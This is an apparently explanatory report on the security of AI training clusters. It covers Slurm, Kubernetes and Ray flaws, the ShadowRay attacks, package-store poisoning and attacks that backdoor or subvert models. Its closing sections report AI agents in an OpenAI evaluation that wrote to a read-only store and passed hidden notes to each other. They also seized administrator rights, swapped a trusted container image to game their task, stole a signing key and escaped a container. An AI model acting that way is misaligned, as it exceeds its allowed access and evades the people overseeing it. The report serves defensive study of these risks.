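# Compromised Cluster Software and Tampering with AI Training Runs

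## How a training run is managed and where it could be altered

A large AI model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is one execution of the process that turns data into those weights. It often lasts weeks and uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), too many to manage by hand. Software therefore selects the machines, starts the training programs, restarts them after a fault, saves copies of the weights and records the results. Anyone who took control of that software could, in principle, change the resulting model. Researchers have published serious flaws in several of these management programs. It is less clear how often such a flaw would let someone alter a model without the developer noticing.

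*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the software behind AI systems into four layers: data acquisition, training, inference (running the finished model for users), and a shared substrate of containers, build systems, logging tools and drivers on which the other layers depend. The paper measures a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies and, counting the dependencies of dependencies, pull in 11,508 packages, or roughly 392 million lines of code. These figures measure the stack's size more than its exposure to attack, since no single training job loads all of it. The shared substrate probably deserves the most attention, because a compromised component there can affect data pipelines, training and serving at once, even if the attacker touches nothing specific to AI.

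### The stages of a run

Few developers describe their training operations in detail. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi does, and its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models, the largest with 375 billion weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that the Chinese company behind TikTok uses to keep its runs going. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, a public facility, is adapting its Alps machine, with 10,752 GPUs, to AI work.

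Every run begins with data. Programs such as Apache Airflow, which executes chains of tasks in order, and Apache Kafka, which passes streams of records between programs, bring in raw text. Other programs filter it, remove duplicates and cut it into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Developers trust the settings of this pipeline as much as its code. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a different routing rule or retry policy can alter a dataset's contents while the sources and the training code stay unchanged. Schuppli and colleagues report that tokenizing also makes text 4 to 100 times more compact, and it leaves files of numbers that nobody can check by reading. The data may also change during the run. The *K2-Horizon* team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and switched to a new data mixture a little before the halfway point.

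An engineer then submits a job, a request that specifies the program to run, its settings and the number of machines. The request usually also specifies a container image, which packages the program with everything it needs. On Alps, users describe their software environment in a short file and name that file when they submit. Whoever builds the image decides which libraries the job will load. Many teams start from ready-made images in NVIDIA's public catalog, and an update to one changes the environment of every training and serving job built on it.

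The scheduler queues the job, assigns machines to it, and has a program on each machine start the containers. The Abu Dhabi institute uses Slurm as its scheduler, inside a homemade tool with three commands: submit launches a run, terminate stops it, and recover relaunches it from the latest valid checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state. ByteRobust builds on Kubernetes, which starts containers in units called pods. A controller outside the job makes the decisions, and an agent inside every training pod carries them out.

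Once the containers are running, each GPU processes its share of the data and computes gradients, the small corrections that training applies to the weights. The GPUs combine their gradients over the network at every step, through libraries such as PyTorch and NVIDIA's NCCL, so each machine has to rely on the numbers it receives from the others. Wan and colleagues, writing about faulty chips, warn that one machine's corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine, and that combining the gradients then hides where the error came from. A deliberate error would spread in the same way.

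Checkpoints protect the run against such faults. The *K2-Horizon* team saved one about every 250 steps, deleted older ones over time and copied completed ones to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the monitor restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint. During the main training of the largest model, 40 rollbacks rewound the run by more than 250 steps, the longest by 4,217. After a rollback, training continues from the saved file, so operators rely on the storage system to return the checkpoint unaltered and on the recovery tool to pick the right one. The monitor checks only the loss, so a change that did not affect the loss would not trigger it.

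Developers evaluate a model during the run as well as after it. The same team kept a subset of checkpoints for this purpose, usually one every 5,000 steps. Frameworks such as HELM and lm-eval-harness run benchmark questions on a checkpoint and produce scores, which a release gate compares with thresholds. Developers also have to trust the gate's configuration (which tests run and what counts as a pass). An experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases records the loss curve, the settings and references to the datasets. Cesarano and Monperrus regard this record as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced, because small differences in GPU scheduling and rounding make two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. Short stretches of a run may still be repeatable. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance engineers sometimes rewind a run by several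 steps after a code change and check that the loss curve repeats bit for bit.

A finished checkpoint goes into a model registry, a catalog of versions from which serving software loads the model. Developers rely on the registry to supply the version they approved and on the serving software to connect users to it. Even if the approved file is unchanged, routing rules can send traffic to another version, and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, produces a model with somewhat different numerical behavior under the same name.

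### Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray

Orchestration software decides which job runs on which machine. One example is Slurm, which comes from supercomputing. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, explains in its *Overview* that the software allocates machines to users for a period, starts and monitors their work, and manages the queue. A central program, slurmctld, keeps track of machines and jobs. On every machine, a smaller program, slurmd, repeatedly waits for work, runs it and reports back. SchedMD compares slurmd to a remote shell, a command line operated from another computer. The comparison is also useful for thinking about security, because the machines in a Slurm cluster are meant to run what the central program sends them.

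Google released Kubernetes as open source in 2014. An operator describes a desired state, such as a certain number of containers running a certain image, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the actual state to match. If a container fails, Kubernetes starts another. It also attaches storage to containers and holds the passwords and keys they use. People commonly call this work "orchestration", although Kubernetes' *Overview* rejects the word because it strictly means executing a fixed sequence of steps. Kubernetes manages the cluster through its control plane. The main parts, according to Red Hat's *Kubernetes overview*, include a server that validates requests, a scheduler that places pods on machines, and a database called etcd that stores the cluster's data.

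A site can use both Slurm and Kubernetes. Schuppli and colleagues keep Slurm for large training jobs and propose adding a Kubernetes cluster for experiment trackers, workflow tools and inference.

Ray is a framework for spreading one program's work over many machines, and teams often run it on machines that Kubernetes or Slurm has already allocated. It divides the work into tasks, places them, moves data between them and recovers from failures. It includes a web dashboard and a job submission service, both of which give full access to the cluster.

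Ray is the clearest example of how much this kind of software depends on a secure environment. According to Ray's *Security* page, Ray is meant for a safe network and trusted code, runs any code it receives, and does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other. Operators have to provide protection outside Ray itself. Version 2.52.0 added built-in token authentication, which supplements an isolated network but does not replace it. Before that, anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster, as Saglam (2025) explained in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, written for Anyscale, the main company behind Ray. Saglam considered this sufficient for trusted environments but not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted ones, and attacks on Ray clusters that were open to the internet support that concern.

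Many training runs use the PyTorch library to exchange gradients. Its security policy, *SECURITY.md*, cites performance as the reason its distributed functions have no authorization step and send messages unencrypted. The developers meant these functions for internal communication only. Runs exchange gradients at every training step, so any check on each message takes time on very expensive machines.

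The other part is social. Supercomputing centers tend to know their users, and Schuppli and colleagues see an advantage in having users whose goals generally align with their own. They add that AI is changing this because the AI community is larger and moves faster, and because its code, which runs on powerful, well-connected machines, is a more attractive target. They have already seen attempts to run a captcha-cracking program on their infrastructure.

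Two of the three programs, Slurm and Kubernetes, have built-in access controls. Slurm can authenticate messages between its components and uses a digital signature to confirm that a job may run on particular machines. Kubernetes has a detailed permissions system. The larger concern with both is how much a single authorized command can do.

### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity*, a policy report (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), applies them to AI. Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data and users' conversations secret, so stealing a model breaches confidentiality. Availability means systems work when people need them. Integrity means nobody has changed the data, the weights or the infrastructure without authorization. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little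 attention. Companies have a reason to prevent outages because they lose revenue during them, and the research institute RAND has produced a framework for protecting weights against theft, but integrity has no equivalent.

They divide attacks on integrity by purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its mildest form is a systematic political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions. A backdoor is harder to find, because the behavior appears only under a condition the attacker chose, which may never arise in testing. The most severe form they consider is a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They judge that current models lack the abilities this requires but may soon acquire them.

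Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route to both, and give most direct changes to the weights a lower priority. Adding random noise to the weights, for example, sharply raises the loss, which a developer can see by comparing it with the values logged at earlier checkpoints. They worry more that an attacker could swap the legitimate weights for a separately trained set. File fingerprints and signatures could expose a swap, but during training the weights change too often to have a stable fingerprint. Their study doesn't cover bugs planted in the training infrastructure to slow a developer down, although they call such attacks "quite plausible." From here on, "sabotage" includes these attacks.

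### What control of the cluster reaches

Someone who can write only to one checkpoint cannot alter the original data, the code, the logs or the older checkpoints, so a developer who compares these with the altered file has a fair chance of finding the discrepancy.

Control of the orchestration software is much broader, because starting a job means giving it code, data, storage and credentials. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* states that even ordinary users who can create workloads in a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster, implicitly get access to the secrets, settings and storage volumes there, and it advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. An administrator of the whole control plane can change any job, including the program it runs, where it reads data, the checkpoint it resumes from, and often the tools that collect its logs. The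 comparison that, according to Banerjee and Aarne, makes noisy weights easy to spot depends on a reliable log and reliable older checkpoints, and this administrator may be able to write to both.

An intruder's change would also arrive among many legitimate ones. Wan and colleagues recorded incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. In 9,582 of those incidents, or 17.3%, people had deliberately stopped training to adjust code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 separate runs in ten days. ByteRobust can replace a job's code without rebuilding its containers, and it holds less urgent updates until the next failure, or for up to 24 hours by default. When restarting does not fix a fault, it automatically rolls back recent code changes. These practices are sensible for a cluster of that size, but they mean that a restart with different code is not by itself evidence of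 tampering.

Someone with broad access to a cluster may still leave traces. ByteRobust stores every code modification in a database so that engineers can trace it later. The Swiss design keeps the settings of its Kubernetes services in Git, a version-control system that records each change, and the *K2-Horizon* checkpoints in Amazon S3 are outside the cluster's own file system. The usefulness of these records depends on whether someone in control of the cluster could rewrite them too. For any of the programs described here, the main questions are therefore whether a change to the data, code or weights could go unnoticed, and what would reveal it.

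## Job schedulers and dashboards

A job submission service is designed to run other people's code. Since each job comes with access to data, storage and credentials, the safety of the service depends almost entirely on who may submit one. If strangers can, the service is exposed in the same way as a server with a flaw that lets them run code, which is among the most serious kinds of flaw.

For most of its history, Ray relied on the surrounding network to control who could use it. Slurm checks users' identities and permissions, and most of its published flaws are failures of those checks.

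### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of any authorization in Ray's job submission service, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run programs on the cluster. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, still marks it "Disputed", which means that the vendor and the people who reported the flaw disagree and the CVE program takes no side.

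Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company did not consider Ray's missing authorization a vulnerability. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster. One of the four repaired bugs let a malformed request run code through the dashboard, but anyone able to send that request could already have asked Ray to run the same code. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held back for fear that users would trust it too much and neglect the network. The company conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised authentication in a future release as an additional layer of defense.

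Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, objected mainly to how this worked in practice. The industry experts it consulted did not know that the dashboard included a job submission service. Many scanning tools skip disputed CVEs, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one at the time, so a security team could scan its systems, find nothing and conclude that they were safe. Ray's own Kubernetes deployment guide also encouraged a setting that made the dashboard listen on every network interface.

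Anyscale's reasoning holds for a cluster that is isolated. It is much less convincing for software that thousands of teams install themselves, many without a security specialist. A developer who leaves isolation to users should at least publish examples that isolate the cluster, but according to Oligo Security, the Kubernetes guide exposed it.

### What intruders did on exposed clusters

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were already using the flaw, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters belonging to medical companies, video analytics firms, universities and others. Most already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells (connections that give an intruder a command line on the machine). The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, nearly three months before the CVE became public. The first miner the researchers noticed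 dated from February 2024.

The attackers had a clear financial reason to choose these machines, because they could earn money by mining cryptocurrency on GPU servers that could cost as much as $858,480 a year on Amazon's cloud. They also copied files of scrambled passwords, which an attacker can try to crack later. On the compromised machines, Oligo Security found readable credentials for production databases, cloud accounts, OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Oligo has stronger evidence that intruders could read these credentials than that they took or used each one.

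The size of the campaign is uncertain. Oligo Security wrote of thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of clusters. In *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the internet-scanning company Censys counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. Part of the gap may arise because a cluster of many machines can show a single public address. Censys also counted hosts that were open to attack on one day, whereas Oligo was looking at intrusions over several months. The estimate of hundreds of clusters fits both accounts better than that of thousands of servers.

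Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. This is weak evidence against Oligo's findings, because people who run free software on their own machines have little reason to report a break-in to its developer. In its own response, Anyscale attributed the problem to "potentially misconfigured" clusters and said that the Ray clusters it hosts for customers, which require authentication, were unaffected. It also released a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports, but warned that a clean result does not prove the ports are closed.

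The number of Ray servers open to the internet still grew, from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign to more than 230,000 by the second, according to Oligo's report *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). Some of these were honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and an open server has not necessarily been compromised. By then the main vulnerability databases listed the flaw, so scanners could find it, but operators had no fixed version to install.

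The second campaign, which Oligo identified in early November 2025, may have started as early as September 2024. Its programs spread from one Ray cluster to another without human direction. Lumelsky and Elbaz observed mining, the theft of credentials for a production database, and attacks that used the clusters to flood websites with traffic. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. GitLab, a code-hosting service, removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and within days they were distributing their programs from GitHub. After GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account running within two hours.

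To stay hidden, these attackers often limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors. They also ran their miner so that Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs at 0% use while the miner was running on them. This matters beyond mining because an operator who judged the cluster's health from that dashboard would have seen nothing wrong.

Attackers could also keep their access for weeks. *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) describes reverse shells on one victim's machines that opened on 21 and 26 September 2025 and remained active until 2 November. Five or six weeks is long enough to cover much of a large training run.

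The same investigation attributes the second campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known since 2026 for inserting malicious code into open-source software, including the security scanner Trivy. The strongest link is an internet address that compromised Ray clusters connected to and that the attackers used to log in to the GitLab accounts holding their tools. GitLab supplied the login data, and the security firm Mandiant also worked on the investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*. Lumelsky and Elbaz are less sure who was behind the activity they trace back to 2020, which could be the work of the same people under another name or of close associates. Sophos, another security company, separately reports a TeamPCP campaign that used exposed Ray dashboards and other open services.

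If the attribution is right, a group that began by using other people's processors without permission later altered software that thousands of developers install, showing that it was willing to tamper with code for money.

### Whether anyone altered a model

The intruders had enough access to change models. Oligo Security wrote that an attacker in the first campaign could have affected a model's integrity or accuracy and infected models during training. In one of its examples, some machines held access tokens for Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, and an intruder could have used the tokens to replace models that the victim had already published. In another, a model on a different cluster was answering live queries, and an intruder could have changed the users' requests or the model's replies without changing the weights.

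In the second campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz found custom model files on some of the machines. One server was connected to a shared drive that held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The researchers discuss these files mostly as things to steal. They do not describe the drive's permissions, which would determine whether an intruder could also have overwritten them.

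There is no public evidence that anyone used this access to alter a model, a dataset or a checkpoint. Neither of Oligo's reports on the campaigns describes such a case. MITRE is an American nonprofit that keeps a standard catalog of attackers' methods. Its *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques for the first campaign, including hijacking computing power and collecting passwords, and none involves changing data or models. MITRE cites Oligo's report for every entry, so its list is not an independent check.

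The absence of reported tampering is only limited evidence that none occurred. Oligo found the intrusions by looking at malicious jobs, miners and network connections. Its reports do not mention comparing any victim's weights with earlier copies, which could reveal an altered checkpoint. Mining is also more likely to become public than tampering, because a miner uses a lot of electricity and processor time and has to contact a server to earn anything, while a small change to a dataset leaves no such trail.

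Still, the attackers' motives make tampering unlikely in these cases. Mining pays by the hour on any machine, and stolen credentials can be sold. A subtly altered model belonging to a video analytics company would be worth very little to a group that was breaking into clusters automatically and in bulk. The campaigns do show that people with modest skills and ordinary criminal aims reached systems that held models and training data, and kept that access for weeks.

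Lumelsky and Elbaz report that competing groups of attackers often shut down legitimate programs, as well as each other's miners, to free up processors. If any of those programs was a training job, the shutdown would have had the same effect on its owner as sabotage, even though the attackers only wanted the processors. A developer might easily have blamed the interruption on one of the many faults that stop large jobs.

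Much of what is known about both campaigns comes from Ray's job history, the dashboard's list of submitted jobs. It still contained the attackers' commands when the researchers looked. But an intruder who uses a job to open a reverse shell can then type commands directly on the machine, and the job history does not record those. The history is also stored on the cluster, where an intruder may be able to alter it.

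### A second flaw, and the arrival of tokens

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected developers' own computers, where many people run a small copy of Ray while they write and test code. Ray had a check to stop web pages from sending it jobs, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the official record, describes the check as an insufficient guard against browser-based attacks. A developer running Ray who visited a malicious website or saw a malicious advertisement could end up running an attacker's commands. Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the check with proper controls on where requests come from.

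At the time, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew only of a demonstration that the attack worked. On 17 August 2026 it added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and it gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to fix it. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, confirmed for Anyscale that the listing was accurate and said that every release since November 2025 had contained the fix. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* adds that CISA gives no details of the attacks and lists their connection to ransomware as unknown. There is no public information on who the victims were or whether any of them was training a model.

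This flaw weakens Anyscale's original argument, because keeping strangers off the network does little to stop a malicious request that comes from a trusted developer's own browser. Saglam acknowledges that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorized to submit work, and recommends that developers turn on authentication on their laptops as well as in production. A web page cannot read or guess the secret token that Ray requires once authentication is on, so this type of attack fails even if it reaches the job service.

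Token authentication arrived in the same version, 2.52.0, two years after Anyscale had promised it. All parts of a cluster share one secret and check it on every incoming request. Saglam wrote in his announcement that the feature would be on by default, with the option of turning it off, but 2.52.0 shipped with it off. This led to another vulnerability record, CVE-2025-34351, published a day after the release. According to GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), a copy of that record in a public vulnerability database, an attacker with network access could still submit jobs to any cluster whose operator had not enabled tokens.

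The default has since been changing in stages. According to Ray's documentation as of November 2026, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. A cluster started from the command line is protected only if a token already exists; otherwise it runs without authentication and logs a warning. Version 2.61 is due to extend the requirement to every cluster, including those that span many machines. A cluster without a token will then not start unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication, according to Ray's development documentation.

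Enabling token authentication closes the route that both ShadowRay campaigns used, because a stranger who finds the dashboard can no longer submit a job. It protects less against someone who already has some access. The token is a single shared password that never expires, and Ray stores it by default as readable text in a file. The intruders in both campaigns collected secrets from files and settings. Ray's documentation also warns that the token is sent over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

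A shared token also doesn't identify who sent a job, because dozens of people and automated services on a busy cluster might know it. An investigator who found a suspicious job would need some other record to learn who sent it. According to Ray's security page, the software has no access controls among developers who use the same cluster. Ray's documentation describes a better option for teams that run it on Kubernetes. Since version 2.55.0, they can base access on Kubernetes' own permissions, which can differ from user to user.

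### Flaws in Slurm's permission checks

In Slurm, ordinary users submit jobs, coordinators manage a group's accounts, operators have wider rights over the whole system, and administrators can change anything the scheduler controls. To exploit most of the flaws that Slurm's maintainers have announced, an attacker must already have some access to the cluster, such as a user's account. This requirement makes mass attacks like ShadowRay harder, but it offers less protection against an employee or against an intruder who has stolen a researcher's password.

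Some of the flaws gave access to other people's files. SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 23.02.6 and 22.05.10 Are Now Available* (2023) announced a fix for CVE-2023-41914, a group of race conditions (errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations) that could let a user take ownership of any file on the system or empty whole directories. Similar problems appeared three years later. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes a flaw that let a user write a file to a location normally closed to them, and its *CVE-2026-65109* describes one that let an attacker delete files on a compute node, one of the machines that run the jobs.

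Flaws of this type are most directly relevant to training data and checkpoints, which are also files. Whether an attacker could have reached them would have depended on the site. If the machines save checkpoints to shared storage that any of them can write to, an attacker who can write to a forbidden location might be able to replace one. If completed checkpoints go to a separate service with its own credentials, the same flaw would probably not give an attacker access to them.

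Other flaws let people raise their own or their colleagues' privileges. Slurm keeps users' roles in an accounting database, and Wickberg (2025) disclosed in *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11* that a mistake in how the database handled permissions let a coordinator make a user an administrator (CVE-2025-43904). The September 2026 releases fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-65140, which let an operator use the database to alter administrators' accounts, according to Wickberg's notice *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9*.

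A coordinator might be a senior student or the head of a research group, someone the site trusts with a budget of computing time but not with other people's jobs. After such a promotion, every command would come from an account with the proper rights, so Slurm would accept it. The best evidence would be the change of role itself, if someone was watching for it.

The messages between Slurm's own programs are also a weak point. In December 2023, Wickberg (2023), in *Slurm versions 23.11.1, 23.02.7, 22.05.11 are now available*, announced fixes for six CVEs and warned that there was no workaround, so operators had to install the new version and restart the affected programs. One of the six let an attacker bypass the check that a message to a compute node is genuine. EGI's *Multiple CRITICAL risk vulnerabilities concerning SLURM* (2023), an advisory from a federation of European research computing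 centers, lists the others, which include a way to overwrite files and a way to inject commands into the accounting database. EGI gave its sites one week to install the update and threatened to suspend those that did not.

Most Slurm sites rely on a separate program called MUNGE to confirm who sent a message. In February 2026 MUNGE's developers disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2026-25506, that could expose the secret key MUNGE uses to do this. Anyone with that key can pose as another user. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, told Slurm operators to treat the flaw as equivalent to giving a local user root access, which is full control of the machine. Slurm itself contained no error, but its security failed because it depended on MUNGE, a small program that few AI developers have probably thought about.

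An attacker could also gain root access through a flaw in Slurm itself. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes a memory error in a Slurm process that runs with root permissions. On a machine that is training a model, someone with root access can read and change the training program, the batch of data in memory and the weights as they are updated. Several other entries in the September 2026 notice describe crashes, which would interrupt jobs without giving anyone control over them. Wickberg does not mention any attack that used the listed flaws.

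Some of the people who find these flaws work for companies with a strong interest in large clusters. Ryan Hall of Meta's Red Team X, a group that tests software by attacking it, reported five of the issues announced in December 2023, and an employee of the supercomputer maker HPE reported the coordinator flaw of 2025. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs for AI training, now also maintains Slurm, one of the main job schedulers. Slurm's maintainers sign their notices as NVIDIA employees, as McMullan (2026) did in July.

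Fixes reach some clusters much sooner than others. Customers with a support contract learned of the 2023 and 2025 flaws two weeks before the public and could ask for a patch. For the September 2026 release, they received notice on 19 August. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) show that Google updated the standard system images for its managed clusters eight days later. Google did not update images built around an older NVIDIA driver, so customers who needed that driver remained exposed to CVE-2026-65107.

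People who install Slurm from a Linux distribution may wait much longer for fixes. In late November 2026, Debian still listed the package in its older supported release as vulnerable to the same flaw. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) delivered fixes for the 2023 file-ownership and message flaws to Ubuntu 22.04 users on 6 May 2026, more than two and a half years after SchedMD repaired the first of them. A university group that relied on its distribution for security updates could have spent that whole period running a scheduler with publicly documented ways to take over other users' files. Large AI developers may well build Slurm directly from the maintainers' releases and so avoid this delay.

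## Cluster administration, package stores and container images

Even a scheduler with no flaws would start whatever software a job requests. That software usually comes from an artifact store, an internal server that distributes packages, container images and sometimes model files. An attacker who wants to change what a training job does can therefore target either the cluster's administration, which issues the job's instructions, or the artifact store, which supplies the programs that carry them out.

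Kubernetes has a built-in role, cluster-admin, that permits every action on every object in a cluster. Someone with this role can edit jobs, read all the passwords and keys stored in Kubernetes, give the role to other accounts, and change the rules about which images may run. They can also start a privileged pod with a machine's own disk attached and use it to read or rewrite the files of other jobs on that machine. The keys may be more useful to an attacker than the machines, because some of them give access to storage and cloud services outside the cluster, where a careful developer would keep spare checkpoints and logs.

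The artifact store is easier to overlook. A common one is JFrog's Artifactory. When a job first requests a public package, Artifactory downloads and caches it, then serves that copy to later jobs. OpenAI set up its research environment this way so that its containers had less direct contact with the internet and could install packages more reliably. This improves security because jobs no longer contact public servers themselves, but one altered copy can reach every later job that requests the package, and it comes from a trusted server.

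Researchers knew of this weakness before 2026. In July 2024 GitHub Security Lab (2024) reported a flaw in Artifactory, CVE-2024-6915, that let an attacker put false content into the cache, and JFrog fixed it a week later in version 7.90.6. The flaw affected only installations that copy packages from another registry, which is the usual reason to have a cache. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the flaw because the models, libraries and containers used to build AI systems all pass through package stores like Artifactory.

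### Tags and digests

One way a job can request a container image is by tag, a readable name such as "training-v2". The store records which image each tag points to, and anyone with permission to publish can usually point a tag at a new image. Engineers like this because they can fix a bug and publish the corrected image under the old tag, and every job will pick it up the next time it starts.

Every container image has a manifest, a short file that lists the hashes of the image's layers and settings. The image's digest is the hash of that manifest, so it identifies the image's exact content. Changing one byte in a layer changes the layer's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest. A machine that requests an image by digest can hash what it receives and reject anything that doesn't match, even if an attacker controls the store.

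The difference between a tag and a digest matters most when a job restarts, as large jobs often do, because a machine might then fetch its image again. If the job request contains a tag, two runs of the same job could use different programs even though the request never changed. With a digest, a new program requires a new request, which a reviewer can find.

A digest doesn't show that the image was sound when the developer recorded the digest, and it doesn't cover packages that the job downloads after starting. A cluster administrator can also replace the digest in the job request, so it protects against someone who controls the store but not someone who controls the cluster. OpenAI lost control of both its store and its cluster in the summer of 2026.

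### Nine days of control over the package store

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models used those skills on the systems around them to look for answers. They ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed what they did.

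Nearly everything known about the events inside the company's network comes from that post and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the findings. Three outside researchers also went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July, and the most serious access to OpenAI's own cluster came six days after that period ended.

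The first signs appeared during training. On 20 April an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, a package store that the agents were only supposed to download from. In May other agents began leaving notes for each other there, and some used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. The people who led the response to the later outage did not know about the notes or did not see what they meant.

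On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store through a flaw in how it checked credential renewal requests. JFrog's entry for CVE-2026-65616 describes a flaw of the same kind, fixed from version 7.146.27 onwards. The agents created administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran their commands inside the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open services on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were passing notes through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

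Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable, and on 5 July another alert went off. This time responders found the plugins, an unauthorized account and repositories, and changes to the store's settings. They concluded that someone had compromised the store at administrator level. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

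For about nine days, the agents could have changed any package or image that this store supplied. OpenAI's list of what responders found includes no altered package, which is reassuring, but the report does not describe a comparison of the stored packages with their public originals. An outage exposed the takeover, and the agents caused it by overloading the store, which an intruder who made a single change and left would not have done.

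### A trusted image replaced

The rebuild closed the known route to administrator rights but left other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. From 9 July the agent in one evaluation job used one of these flaws, CVE-2026-66384, to place its own image in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a collection of security tasks. The agent was trying to make its target machine start from its own image, which would have made the task trivial.

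OpenAI confirmed that the replacement worked. If its systems had then created or restarted a container of that kind, they could have automatically fetched and run the false image. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did so.

This case shows the weakness of identifying images by name. The job requests would not have changed, and the company's own server would have delivered the false image under the right name. OpenAI's warning that later requests might have received the wrong image suggests that jobs requested it by name. A request by digest should have failed, because the false image has a different hash. The image was part of an evaluation, so the likely damage was a false test result. Caches also hold images for training jobs, where the same substitution would have put an outsider's program alongside the model weights.

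JFrog's advisories rate CVE-2026-66384 "Medium", so a team that installs urgent fixes first could reasonably have left it for later. According to JFrog, the flaw lets a logged-in user write data outside the intended part of the image cache, and the affected releases include those before 7.146.35. Two related flaws that JFrog published on the same day, 12 August, are rated "High". CVE-2026-69105 could let someone without an account place untrusted package content in the cache, and CVE-2026-69106 could let a user with few rights alter the cached descriptions that determine which content a job retrieves.

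Between 27 July and 28 August, JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws, more than twice as many as it listed for the previous four and a half years. OpenAI had reported several flaws to JFrog that its models found while it reviewed the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The increase mostly suggests that people had searched little before, since the software probably did not get worse that quickly. The last of the 43, CVE-2026-82329, is critical and, in a default installation, could give administrator rights to anyone able to reach the store over the network. JFrog has released fixed versions for each supported branch.

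### Administrator access to a cluster

On 13 July agents stole the key that the Artifactory package store uses to sign administrator credentials, which let them issue valid credentials to themselves. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found leftover key material in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read, and used it to become administrators again. They could make a new credential whenever they wanted one, so they did not need to keep a program running in the store. The store accepted the credentials because the signatures were genuine, although a genuine signature proved only that the sender had the key.

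On the same day, agents escaped an Artifactory container and took full control of the host machine. They exploited CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reports that CISA has since added this flaw and one of the JFrog flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

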